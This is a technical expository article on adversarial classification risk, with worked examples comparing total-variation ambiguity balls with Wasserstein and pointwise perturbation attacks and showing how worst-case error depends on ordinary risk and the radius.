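# Adversarial classification risk under total-variation ambiguity sets

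## What does it mean to move probability mass instead of points?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a scan. Adversarial classification risk is the classifier's error rate when an attacker may interfere with the data. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, usually assumes an attacker who can alter every input by a small amount. Robust statistics has long studied an attacker who leaves most of the data alone but can change a fixed fraction of it in any way. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) traces that work to Peter Huber's 1965 paper on robust tests. The usual measure of the fraction is total-variation (TV) distance, and the distributions within a given TV distance of the data distribution form a total-variation ambiguity set.

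### Ten records on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x and each label is 0 or 1. The classifier h predicts 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 if x < 0. The data distribution P gives probability 0.1 to each of ten records: label 0 at −4, −3, −2, −0.4 and 1, and label 1 at 0.3, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The error set E contains every pair (x, y) on which h predicts a label other than y. Here that means the right half of the line with label 0 and the left half with label 1. E depends only on the classifier, and most of it lies where there are no data. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a pair in E and 0 for any other pair. Its average under P is the ordinary risk, R(h) = P(E). One record in ten, the one with label 0 at x = 1, lies in E, so R(h) = 0.1. (The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so in practice training minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in such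 as cross-entropy.)

Now let an attacker move each input by at most ε while its label stays the same. This is the pointwise attack. The inputs within ε of x make up the perturbation ball around x, which on a line is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. The pointwise adversarial risk is the probability that the ball contains an input on which h gets the record's label wrong:

R_ε(h) = P{(x, y) : h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε}

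With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move the record at −0.4 to 0.1 and the record at 0.3 to −0.2. These two new errors and the existing one bring R_ε(h) to 0.3. The increase over the ordinary risk, V_ε(h) = R_ε(h) − R(h) = 0.2, is the vulnerable mass, which is the probability of inputs that h classifies correctly but that the attacker can turn into errors. Raising ε to 2.5 lets the attacker move the records at −2 and 2 across the decision boundary as well, which increases the risk to 0.5. The attacker's gain from a larger ε depends on how much correctly classified data lies near the boundary.

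*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines the risk in the same way, with a penalty of 1 whenever a perturbation can move a point into the opposite class. *Concave Certificates* (2026) calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if the probability of incurring this penalty is at most δ. This δ is an upper bound on the risk, not the TV radius that δ denotes below.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found no universally accepted definition of adversarial risk, even for two classes in Euclidean space. In the version above, a record keeps its label when it moves from x to x′, and a prediction at x′ is wrong if it differs from that label. Pydi and Jog point out that even the best possible classifier can then have positive adversarial risk, and that zero risk requires the two classes to be at least 2ε apart. Other definitions count an error when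 the prediction changes between x and x′, or when the prediction at x′ differs from the true label there. Those definitions are more lenient toward a perfect classifier, and their values are not interchangeable with R_ε(h).

### Total-variation distance

An attacker who moves probability mass turns P into another distribution Q, and a coupling describes how the mass moves. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z alone follows P and Z′ alone follows Q. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A coupling then specifies how much sand goes from each origin in the first pile to each destination in the second. There are usually many ways to reshape one pile into the other, each with its own coupling.

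TV distance is the share of sand that the most economical plan has to move:

TV(P, Q) = the least probability, over all couplings, that Z ≠ Z′

How far the sand travels does not enter. The more familiar definition makes no mention of movement:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(B) − Q(B)| over all events B

Take three points at 0, 1 and 10. Let P give them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let Q give them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The event on which P and Q disagree most is "the outcome is 10", with probability 0.2 under P and 0.4 under Q. (Its complement has the same gap.) So the TV distance is 0.2. The following plan achieves the same number by moving sand:

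| From / to | 0 | 1 | 10 | Total under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total under Q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal entries give the mass that stays in place. They sum to 0.8, so the remaining 0.2 moves. No plan can move less, because the mass that stays at a point cannot exceed the mass that either P or Q assigns to that point. Some plans move much more. For example, if the destination is independent of the origin, only 0.34 stays in place.

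The same reasoning shows that the two definitions agree for all finite distributions. Under any coupling, P(B) exceeds Q(B) by at most the probability that Z lies in B while Z′ lies outside it, which is at most the probability that Z ≠ Z′. So no event can have a gap larger than the share that a plan moves. A plan that leaves the smaller of P(z) and Q(z) in place at every point z achieves this bound, because it moves exactly the surplus of P over Q, which is the gap on the event "P(z) > Q(z)". Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for general spaces. They also give a third form, half the sum of the absolute differences, which in the example is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

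"Total variation" can also mean a property of a single function, roughly how much it rises and falls, which is different from the TV distance between two probability distributions. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) connects the total variation of a function with the perimeter of a decision boundary, and *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) compares it with a classic method of image denoising.

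### Two balls, two budgets

An ambiguity set is a set of distributions among which the worst case is taken. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the practice of choosing a model by its performance in that worst case:

minimize over h the largest value, over Q in the ambiguity set, of the expected loss of h under Q

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Later work often defines the ambiguity set as a ball around a reference distribution, and the choice of distance determines what the attacker can do.

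The TV ball of radius δ contains every distribution Q with TV(P, Q) ≤ δ. The TV-robust risk of h is the largest probability of the error set E under any distribution in this ball.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r for which some coupling moves no mass farther than r. The W∞ ball of radius ε around P contains every distribution that an attacker can reach from P by moving no mass farther than ε. It is the counterpart of the pointwise attack, and Pydi and Jog show that, under mild conditions, the worst-case error over the ball equals R_ε(h).

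In the three-point example, the W∞ distance is 9. Q has an extra 0.2 of mass at the point 10, and the nearest point it can come from is 1. Taking all 0.2 from 1 leaves that point short by 0.1, which has to come from 0. This plan moves 0.3 of the mass, more than the plan in the table, but the longest distance it moves any mass is 9 instead of 10. So a plan that is best by one measure need not be best by the other. If the third point is moved from 10 to 1,000, the TV distance stays at 0.2 while the W∞ distance grows to 999.

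If we shift all ten records to the right by 0.01 and leave their labels unchanged, the W∞ distance is 0.01 and h makes the same predictions. The TV distance, however, is 1, its maximum, because no mass remains where it was. If we instead move only the record with label 1 at 5, putting it at −1,000, the TV distance is 0.1 and the W∞ distance is slightly more than 1,000. Kuhn and colleagues note that W∞ depends only on the largest transport distance, regardless of how much mass travels. The TV distance depends only on how much mass moves.

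The jump to a TV distance of 1 depends on the data being isolated points. Shifting a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 by 0.01 gives a TV distance of only 0.01, because the old and new distributions overlap almost entirely. But DRO usually uses the empirical distribution as its reference, which gives each of n training records probability 1/n. Those records are isolated points, so shifting all of them even slightly can exceed any TV budget below 1.

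### Conventions that change the results

Papers that speak of a "total-variation ball" do not all mean the same set. They differ in three ways that affect the answer.

Definitions of total variation distance differ by a factor of two. Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2015), in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*, use the whole sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance), so their radius R runs from 0 to 2 and their worst-case formulas contain R/2. Kuhn and colleagues and *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) use half the sum, so their radii run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.2 on the 0-to-2 scale therefore allows an attacker to move 10% of the mass. Anyone who uses that radius on the 0-to-1 scale without halving it will claim twice the protection that the original result provides.

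Papers also differ on where the mass may land. TV distance itself imposes no restriction. *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity* (2014) notes that it does not require absolute continuity, the condition that Q place no mass where P has none. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the DRO literature adds this condition anyway. In the resulting restricted TV ball, the attacker can only reweight existing data. The restricted ball is appealing partly because, with finitely many records, the search for the worst distribution becomes a finite convex program.

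Restricting the ball to reweightings of the training records can greatly understate the worst-case error under the 0-1 loss. If h classifies every training record correctly, then P and all its reweightings give E probability zero, so the worst-case error over the restricted ball is zero at any radius. In the unrestricted ball, an attacker with δ = 0.05 can put 5% of the mass into E, as long as E contains some possible input. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses ambiguity sets that include the unrestricted TV ball as a special case, and describes the freedom to leave the training data's support as an important feature of its approach.

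The last difference concerns labels. A joint ball surrounds the distribution of the pair (x, y), so an attacker may change labels and class proportions as well as inputs. In the ten-record example, changing one label uses 0.1 of the TV budget, the same as moving one input. Class-conditional balls surround the input distribution of each class separately, and the class proportions stay fixed. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, put such a TV ball around each of two distributions and compare this model with Huber's contamination model, in which the attacker is strictly weaker at the same level. Gül also allows the two classes to have different radii.

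Even when no label changes, the two constructions can give very different protection to a rare class. If the class proportions π_y stay fixed, the joint TV distance is the weighted average of the distances within the classes:

TV(P, Q) = Σ_y π_y · TV(P_y, Q_y)

When class proportions are fixed, the joint total-variation distance is the average of the class-conditional distances, weighted by class proportion, because the half-sum splits by label. Suppose one class makes up 2% of the data. A joint ball with δ = 0.02 lets the attacker replace every input in that class, while class-conditional balls with the same radius let the attacker replace only 2% of them. The joint ball contains every distribution that the class-conditional balls allow, along with many harsher ones, so a guarantee for the joint ball also holds for the class-conditional balls, but a guarantee for the class-conditional balls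 need not hold for the joint ball.

Wasserstein balls raise the same question about labels, but their transport cost can be chosen to control relabelling. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) defines the cost as the distance between the inputs, plus a constant κ if the label changes. In their discussion of adversarial training, Bungert and colleagues give a cost that is infinite when the labels differ, which rules out relabelling.

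From here on, TV distance runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the radius of a TV ball that is joint and unrestricted by default. The W∞ ball and the pointwise attack keep labels fixed. Perturbation balls are closed, so a move of exactly ε is allowed. Bungert and colleagues use open balls, in part to avoid sets so irregular that their probability is undefined, a problem that Pydi and Jog treat at length. The results below assume that the relevant probabilities are defined. P may be the true data distribution or the empirical one, since the definitions are the same for both.

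### Which situations fit which budget

Altered images are the standard example of a pointwise attack. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice. Small errors in sensor readings fit the same description. The budget ε limits the change to each input, but the attacker can change every input the classifier receives.

The TV budget suits cases where most of the data stay the same. In the simplest case, someone overwrites 3% of the records in a database. The new empirical distribution is then within TV distance 0.03 of the old one, whatever the new records contain. The same reasoning applies to a new subpopulation. If a clinic begins to see a kind of patient absent from its training data, and these patients make up 4% of new cases, the new distribution is 0.96 P + 0.04 N, where P is the old distribution and N describes the new patients. Its TV distance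 from P is at most 0.04, however unusual the new patients are.

A change in the traffic mix also moves probability mass. If the share of uploads from mobile phones rises from 30% to 45% while the distribution within each group stays the same, the TV distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.15. It is smaller if phone uploads resemble the rest.

Aolaritei and colleagues make a similar distinction, giving pixel-level changes as an example of a local perturbation and population-wide shifts in features as an example of a global one. Whether TV suits the second example depends on the kind of shift. A change in the proportions of a population uses little of the TV budget if the proportions change little. If instead every patient's reading rises slightly because the hospital has bought a new instrument, the change is population-wide but small for each patient, and W∞ is the more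 natural measure.

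## How large can the error become when a fraction of the mass may move anywhere?

For a fixed classifier h, the worst case over a TV ball depends on only two numbers, the ordinary risk and the radius. If the error set E contains at least one possible pair (x, y), then

TV-robust risk of h = min(1, R(h) + δ)

If a classifier errs on 8% of cases and an attacker may move 5% of the probability mass, the error rate can rise to 13% but no higher.

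### Proof

The upper bound comes straight from the definition of TV distance. E is an event, and the probabilities that P and Q give to an event differ by at most TV(P, Q). Every Q in the ball therefore satisfies

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q) ≤ R(h) + δ

Since Q(E) is a probability, it cannot exceed 1 either.

A distribution in the ball reaches the bound. P has mass 1 − R(h) outside E, where h is correct. The attacker chooses any pair z₀ in E and moves m = min(δ, 1 − R(h)) of that mass to z₀, taking the same proportion from every part of it. The mass already in E stays where it is, so the new distribution Q gives E the probability R(h) + m = min(1, R(h) + δ). Only m of the mass moved, so TV(P, Q) ≤ m ≤ δ, and Q lies in the ball.

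Suppose R(h) = 0.08 and δ = 0.05. Out of 1,000 records of equal weight, the classifier gets 920 right and 80 wrong. The attacker overwrites 50 of the 920 with copies of z₀, which leaves 870 right and 130 wrong.

The attacker can reach 130 errors in many other ways. Any 50 of the 920 records can be replaced, and the replacements can differ from one another as long as h misclassifies each one. The attacker can also change only the labels of 50 records, because the joint ball allows relabelling. Relabelling is also why E is rarely empty. If every input may occur with at least two labels, pairing any input with a label that h does not predict gives a member of E.

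Moving mass out of E instead lowers the error rate to max(0, R(h) − δ). The error rate in the example ranges from 3% to 13% across the ball.

### Why the 0-1 loss gives such a simple answer

Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, solve the problem for bounded losses in general. On the 0-to-1 scale for TV distance, their upper bound is

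worst expected loss ≤ expected loss under P + δ × (largest possible loss − smallest possible loss)

The attacker reaches this bound by moving δ of the mass from where the loss is smallest to where it is largest, which is possible only if at least δ of the mass has the smallest loss. Suppose the loss is 0, 1 or 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The expected loss is 1.5, and for δ = 0.2 the bound is 2.1. But only 0.1 of the mass has loss 0, so the attacker has to take the other 0.1 from the outcome with loss 1. Moving that mass increases the expected loss by 2 per unit instead of 3, so the worst expected loss is 2.0.

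The 0-1 loss has no intermediate values. Every unit of mass is either an error already or available at the full gain of 1, so the attacker runs out of cheap mass only when the error rate has reached 1. In the general result of Charalambous and colleagues, the worst case stops growing once δ reaches 1 minus the probability of the largest loss. For the 0-1 loss that is 1 − R(h), the same point at which the formula above levels off. (If a loss has no upper limit, as is common with cross-entropy, its worst case over the unrestricted ball is infinite for every positive δ.)

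De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, gives the same solution for finite sets as a procedure for finding the smallest expectation in the ball. Applied to minus the loss, the procedure finds the largest expected loss. It moves a total mass of δ to the outcome with the largest loss, taking it first from the outcomes with the smallest losses. The proof takes an optimal distribution and shows that it stays optimal when any mass placed differently is moved to where the procedure would put it. De Bock needed the expression for work on the robustness of probabilistic classifiers and reports finding no closed form in the literature, although Charalambous and colleagues had derived an equivalent one for finite sets.

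### Geometry drops out, and the ranking stays the same

The formula contains no distances. In the ten-record example of the previous section, R(h) = 0.1, so the TV-robust risk for δ = 0.05 is 0.15. It stays at 0.15 if all ten inputs are multiplied or divided by 1,000 and the decision boundary stays at 0. The pointwise adversarial risk, for an attacker who can move each input by 0.5, changes in both cases. Multiplying moves the correctly classified records closest to the boundary to −400 and 300, so the attacker can no longer create new errors and the risk falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Dividing puts all ten inputs within 0.5 of the boundary, so the risk rises to 1.

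The TV-robust risk therefore does not depend on the margin (the distance from a record to the decision boundary) or on the dimension of the input. A classifier that uses ten blood measurements and one that uses a million pixels have the same TV-robust risk if they have the same ordinary risk.

The TV attacker adds the same δ to the risk of every classifier, up to a maximum risk of 1. If two classifiers have ordinary risks of 0.08 and 0.10, their TV-robust risks for δ = 0.05 are 0.13 and 0.15. The gap stays at 0.02 until δ = 0.90, when the less accurate classifier reaches a risk of 1, and it closes at δ = 0.92. Choosing the classifier with the smallest TV-robust risk therefore means choosing the one that is most accurate on P, unless δ is large enough to create ties at 1. TV-robust risk is a valid bound on the damage, but it is the same for equally accurate classifiers, so it can't help a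 developer choose between them.

### Other divergence balls preserve the ranking too

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the ranking also holds when any f-divergence replaces TV distance. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and the weight r(x, y) is the ratio of the probability under Q to the probability under P. The choice f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives TV distance, f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson chi-squared divergence.

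Their Theorem 1 assumes the 0-1 loss, a positive radius, and an ambiguity set that admits only distributions placing no mass where P has none. Write R_adv(h) for the largest error probability over such a set. For any two settings of a model's parameters, giving classifiers h₁ and h₂:

- If R_adv(h₁) < 1, then R_adv(h₁) < R_adv(h₂) exactly when R(h₁) < R(h₂).
- If R_adv(h₁) = 1 and R(h₁) ≤ R(h₂), then R_adv(h₂) = 1.

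The same relation holds if we replace P with the empirical distribution. The theorem's assumptions cover the restricted TV ball but not the unrestricted one. For the unrestricted ball, the ranking follows from the formula min(1, R(h) + δ).

The proof first replaces the attacker's weights by two averages, r₁ for pairs in E and r₀ for all other pairs. This leaves the error probability unchanged, and because f is convex it cannot increase the divergence. The attacker's problem then has only two unknowns:

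maximize R(h) · r₁, subject to (1 − R(h)) · r₀ + R(h) · r₁ = 1 and (1 − R(h)) · f(r₀) + R(h) · f(r₁) ≤ radius

The attacker's problem depends on the classifier only through R(h), so two classifiers with the same ordinary risk have the same adversarial risk. If one classifier has a higher ordinary risk than another, it also has a higher adversarial risk, provided the better classifier's adversarial risk is below 1. Suppose first that the worse classifier's ordinary risk already equals or exceeds the better one's adversarial risk. Then any further increase puts it above that level. Otherwise, the attacker can raise the worse classifier's error to that level by moving less than the allowed mass, and can raise it further by moving the rest.

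The chi-squared ball shows that the worst case need not be as simple as R(h) + δ for the ranking to hold. After the averaging step there are only two outcomes, "error" and "correct", and De Bock's closed form for two outcomes gives a worst-case error of

min(1, R(h) + √(radius × R(h) × (1 − R(h))))

With a radius of 0.05, which is not comparable with a TV radius of 0.05, classifiers with ordinary risks of 0.08 and 0.10 have worst-case errors of about 0.141 and 0.167. The gap between them widens from 0.02 to about 0.026, but the classifier with the lower ordinary risk still has the lower worst-case error.

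Hu and colleagues draw a practical conclusion. Anyone who tunes a model's settings by its adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss will end up with the settings that minimize error on the training distribution. They trace this to the attacker's freedom, since nothing ties the weight of one pair (x, y) to the weight of another. The attacker simply gives more weight to whatever the classifier gets wrong. (Two further theorems in the paper concern surrogate losses and training.)

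### When the attacker can only reweight

In the restricted TV ball, the attacker cannot put mass on a new point z₀. If R(h) > 0, this makes no difference to the total, because the attacker can move mass onto the errors that P already contains. With R(h) = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, multiplying the weight of every error by 1.625 and of every correct pair by about 0.946 brings the error rate to 0.13. If R(h) = 0, the worst-case error is zero at every radius, as noted earlier:

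restricted TV-robust risk of h = min(1, R(h) + δ) if R(h) > 0, and 0 if R(h) = 0

The worst-case error rate jumps as soon as the ordinary risk rises above zero. Suppose a model gets one of its 1,000 training records wrong. For δ = 0.05, the attacker can multiply that record's weight by 51 and produce an error rate of 5.1%. If the model then learns to classify that record correctly, the worst case drops to zero. With a chi-squared ball, the worst case instead shrinks smoothly to zero along with the ordinary risk. At a radius of 0.05, a single error in 1,000 gives a worst case of about 0.8%.

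Even a lookup table that stores every training record and returns "no tumour" for every other scan can achieve this zero. If no scan is stored with two different labels, the table makes no training errors, so its restricted TV-robust risk is zero even for δ = 1. It would still miss the tumour in any new patient whose scan is not in the table.

The unrestricted ball gives δ instead of zero for every model that fits the training set, so it does not distinguish the lookup table from a model that has learned to recognize tumours. To tell them apart, a developer needs error rates on records that neither model saw in training. Those rates can then replace R(h) in the formula.

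### Separate balls for each class

Now give the attacker class-conditional balls of radius δ, so that the class proportions π_y stay fixed. Let E_y be the set of inputs on which h predicts a label other than y, and R_y the error rate within class y. Changes in one class use up none of the budget in another, so the attacker can maximize the error in each class separately. The earlier proof applies to each class in turn, and the worst-case error is

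Σ_y π_y · w_y, with w_y = min(1, R_y + δ) if E_y is non-empty, and w_y = 0 if E_y is empty

(If the classes have different radii, as Gül allows, each class uses its own.)

In one example problem, 90% of cases are negative and 10% are positive. Classifier A errs on 2% of the negatives and 62% of the positives, so its ordinary risk is 0.018 + 0.062 = 0.08. For δ = 0.05, the class error rates can rise to 7% and 67%, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.063 + 0.067 = 0.13. This equals the value for the joint ball. The two values agree whenever every E_y is non-empty and no class has reached an error rate of 1, because raising every class's error rate by δ raises their weighted average by δ.

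The totals are equal, but the joint ball again protects the rare class less. Only 3.8% of all cases are positives that A classifies correctly, so a joint budget of 5% is enough to make A misclassify every positive. With class-conditional balls, A's error rate on positives is at most 67%.

At large radii, a classifier with lower ordinary risk can have higher worst-case error. Suppose classifier B errs on 7.5% of each class, which makes it slightly more accurate than A overall. For δ = 0.5, the worst-case error of B is 0.575. For A, the error on negatives rises to 52%, but the error on positives cannot exceed 100%, so the total is 0.468 + 0.1 = 0.568. A has the lower worst-case error because its error on positives reaches 100% before the attacker has used the full budget for that class.

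An empty error region can reverse the ranking at small radii as well. E_y is empty only if h predicts y for every possible input, so the exception concerns classifiers that always give the same answer. In the same problem, a classifier that always answers "negative" has an ordinary risk of 0.1. The positives are all errors already, and no change of input can make it wrong about a negative. Its worst-case error is therefore 0.1 at every radius. A classifier with an ordinary risk of 0.06 has a worst-case error of 0.11 for δ = 0.05, provided neither class has reached an error rate of 1, and so it ranks below one that ignores its input. Over the joint ball, the constant classifier has a worst-case error of 0.15, because there the attacker can also change labels or raise the proportion of positives. (Which classifiers minimize each worst case is a separate question, taken up later.)

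### How much the error changes under a particular shift

The first half of the proof applies to any two distributions, whether or not an attacker chose one of them:

|Q(E) − P(E)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The risk rises by the full TV distance when Q gives at least as much probability as P to every part of E and at most as much to every part outside E. All the mass that must move to turn P into Q then goes from correct predictions to errors. If all of it goes the other way, the risk falls by the full TV distance. Mass that moves from one correctly classified record to another adds to the TV distance without changing the error rate, so most real shifts change the risk by less than the bound.

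In the clinic from the previous section, a new kind of patient makes up 4% of cases. If the classifier has an ordinary risk of 0.08 on the old patients and is wrong about every new one, its error rate becomes 0.96 × 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.1168. The TV formula with δ = 0.04 gives a higher worst case of 0.12, because a TV attacker would replace only correctly classified patients, while the new patients displace old ones in proportion, including some the classifier already got wrong. This is why Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, is weaker than a TV ball of the same size, with a worst case of R(h) + δ(1 − R(h)).

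The gap is much larger in the traffic-mix example. Suppose a classifier errs on 15% of uploads from mobile phones and 5% of other uploads. If phones' share of the traffic rises from 30% to 45%, the risk rises from 0.08 to 0.095. The TV distance between the two mixtures can be as large as 0.15, ten times the actual increase of 0.015. For the risk to rise by 0.15, the classifier would have to be wrong about every phone upload and right about all the others.

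A shift of this kind can also change which classifier is better. A second classifier that errs on 9% of each group is worse than the first at the old mix (0.09 against 0.08) and better at the new one (0.09 against 0.095). Hu and colleagues use this fact in their alternative to f-divergence balls, where the user divides the data into groups and the attacker may change the proportions of the groups but not the distribution within any of them. For a Pearson chi-squared ball with a small radius, the worst-case error is the ordinary risk plus the square root of the radius times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups, so two classifiers with the same ordinary risk can have different worst-case errors.

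If the groups are the classes, this attacker can change the class proportions but not the inputs within each class, which is the reverse of the attacker with class-conditional balls. Hu and colleagues tested linear models against such changes, using a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. On the "adult" dataset, ordinary training gave an error rate of 15.3% on held-out data and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Training against changes in the class proportions gave an ordinary error rate of 18.7% and a worst-case error of 19.1%. The model with the higher ordinary error therefore had a much lower worst-case error, an ordering that Theorem 1 rules out when the attacker can reweight every record separately.

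## When does a total-variation ball match, cover or miss a pointwise attack?

An attacker who moves every input a short distance also changes the distribution of the data, so the pointwise adversarial risk R_ε(h), like the TV-robust risk, is a worst case over a set of distributions. For any one classifier, some TV ball gives the same risk as the pointwise attack, but the radius of that ball depends on the classifier. On the same data, the radius can be 0 for one classifier and 0.99 for another.

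### The pointwise attack as a set of distributions

Let P_y be the input distribution of class y, with π_y and E_y again its share of the data and its error region. Then

R_ε(h) = the largest value of Σ_y π_y · Q_y(E_y), over all Q_y with W∞(P_y, Q_y) ≤ ε

The proof expands each error region E_y by ε to get E_y^ε, the set of inputs from which a move of at most ε can reach E_y. The attacker can produce an error on a record of class y exactly when its input lies in E_y^ε, so R_ε(h) = Σ_y π_y · P_y(E_y^ε). It remains to prove that P_y(E_y^ε) is also the largest probability that any Q_y in the W∞ ball assigns to E_y.

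Q_y(E_y) can be at most P_y(E_y^ε). Some plan turns P_y into Q_y without moving any mass farther than ε, so all the mass that ends in E_y started in E_y^ε.

To reach the bound, the attacker needs a map that sends each point of E_y^ε to a point of E_y at most ε away and leaves all other points unchanged. In the ten-record example, inputs with label 0 are errors when x ≥ 0, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker adds 0.5 to those in [−0.5, 0). Inputs with label 1 are errors when x < 0, so the attacker subtracts 0.5 from those in [0, 0.5). The expanded regions contain the records at −0.4 and 1 with label 0 and the record at 0.3 with label 1. Together these records have probability 0.3, the value of R_ε(h) found earlier.

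### Conditions for the equivalence

An irregular error region may have no such formula, in which case the attacker has to choose a destination for each point separately. These choices must form a measurable map, so that the moved mass has a well-defined probability in every region. Pydi and Jog obtain such a map from a measurable-selection theorem. They prove the equivalence for two classes when the inputs form a complete, separable metric space, such as Euclidean space, and the region where h predicts 1 is a Borel set, meaning a set built from open sets by countably many set operations.

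The expanded region need not be a Borel set, even when the original region is. Pydi and Jog construct a counterexample in three dimensions. They take a Borel set in a flat strip whose projection onto one axis is not Borel, and bend the strip into a half-cylinder of radius ε around that axis. A point on the axis is then within ε of the bent set exactly when it belongs to the projection. They therefore use the universal completion, a larger family of sets that includes all such expansions and to which every probability distribution extends. In Euclidean space, they also prove the equivalence for every Lebesgue-measurable decision region. That proof shows that a worst distribution exists but does not give a map that produces it.

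A more practical difficulty is that the risk can depend on how the edge of the perturbation ball is treated. In the ten-record example, the record with label 1 at 0.3 is at distance 0.3 from the error region x < 0, but a move of exactly 0.3 takes it only to 0, where h still predicts 1. The risk is therefore 0.1 at ε = 0.3 and 0.2 at any slightly larger ε. A definition that counts every input at distance at most ε from the error region would already give 0.2 at ε = 0.3. Pydi and Jog show that the two definitions agree in Euclidean space when the class distributions have densities. For empirical distributions, *Concave Certificates* bounds the W∞ worst case below by the average worst loss over balls of radius ε and above by the same average over slightly larger balls. These bounds do not require the loss to be continuous or the distance to be a metric. In the example at ε = 0.3, the bounds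 are 0.1 and 0.2, and the exact value is 0.1.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) represents the pointwise attack with a transport cost that is zero for permitted moves and infinite for all others. It notes that the resulting adversarial risk is not continuous in general, which makes the statistical theory harder. For instance, with ε = 0.4 the attacker can move the record at −0.4 exactly to the boundary and cause an error. If that record were at −0.401, the risk would be 0.2 instead of 0.3.

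Earlier papers proved versions of the same equivalence. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, treat losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, allow the attacker to choose each input's destination at random. The later result for Borel regions implies that this randomness does not help the attacker under the 0-1 loss, since a deterministic map already reaches the maximum. The equivalence also holds for surrogate losses when the worst loss within ε of each input replaces the 0-1 penalty. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses this version to study what training with such losses achieves.

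### How the W∞ ball differs from its neighbours

Only the W∞ ball limits each move separately. The more common Wasserstein distances of finite order limit an average, such as the mean distance the mass travels. Khim and Loh, and Pydi and Jog in their 2019 paper, prove that a ball of finite order has at least as large a worst-case risk as the W∞ ball of the same radius. In the ten-record example, suppose the attacker may move the data by 0.5 on average, without changing labels. Moving the four correctly classified records nearest the boundary across it uses 0.47 of the 0.5, and the rest is enough to move a tenth of another record. The risk can come arbitrarily close to 0.51, compared with 0.3 for an attacker who may move every record by at most 0.5.

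A pair of inequalities makes the comparison with TV distance more direct. If Q is in the W∞ ball of radius ε around P, then every event A satisfies

Q(A) ≤ P(A^ε)

where A^ε is A expanded by ε. If Q is in the TV ball of radius δ, every event satisfies

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + δ

The W∞ attacker gains only the probability that lies just outside A, which may be nothing or nearly everything. The TV attacker gains up to δ wherever the data lie. (The Lévy–Prokhorov balls of a later section allow both kinds of gain.)

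With class proportions fixed, the joint TV distance is the average of the TV distances within the classes, whereas the joint W∞ distance, with relabelling forbidden, is the largest of the within-class W∞ distances. A pointwise attacker with budget ε therefore has exactly that budget in every class, however rare, and defining the W∞ ball jointly or class by class gives the same set.

Because W∞ distance is symmetric, the equivalence also helps when an attacker has altered the training data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who moves training inputs by at most ε and keeps their labels correct. The original distribution then lies in the W∞ ball around the altered one, so a classifier's ordinary risk on the original data is at most its pointwise adversarial risk on the altered data. The bound can fail if the defender underestimates ε and may be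 loose if the defender overestimates it. A TV ball gives a similar guarantee when the attacker has overwritten a few records, but none when the attacker has moved every record slightly, because the TV distance between the two empirical distributions can then be 1.

### The radius that matches a pointwise attack

To reach R_ε(h), an attacker only has to move the inputs that h classifies correctly but that have an error within reach. The probability of these inputs is the vulnerable mass, V_ε(h) = R_ε(h) − R(h).

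Let Q be the distribution after this economical attack. Since the attacker moved only V_ε(h) of the mass, TV(P, Q) ≤ V_ε(h). The probability of the error set E rose by V_ε(h), and no event can change by more than the TV distance, so TV(P, Q) ≥ V_ε(h). The distance is therefore exactly V_ε(h). The TV ball of this radius contains Q, and because its worst-case risk is min(1, R(h) + δ), it gives

R(h) + V_ε(h) = R_ε(h)

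A smaller ball contains no distribution that achieves R_ε(h), because reaching that error rate requires E to gain V_ε(h) in probability.

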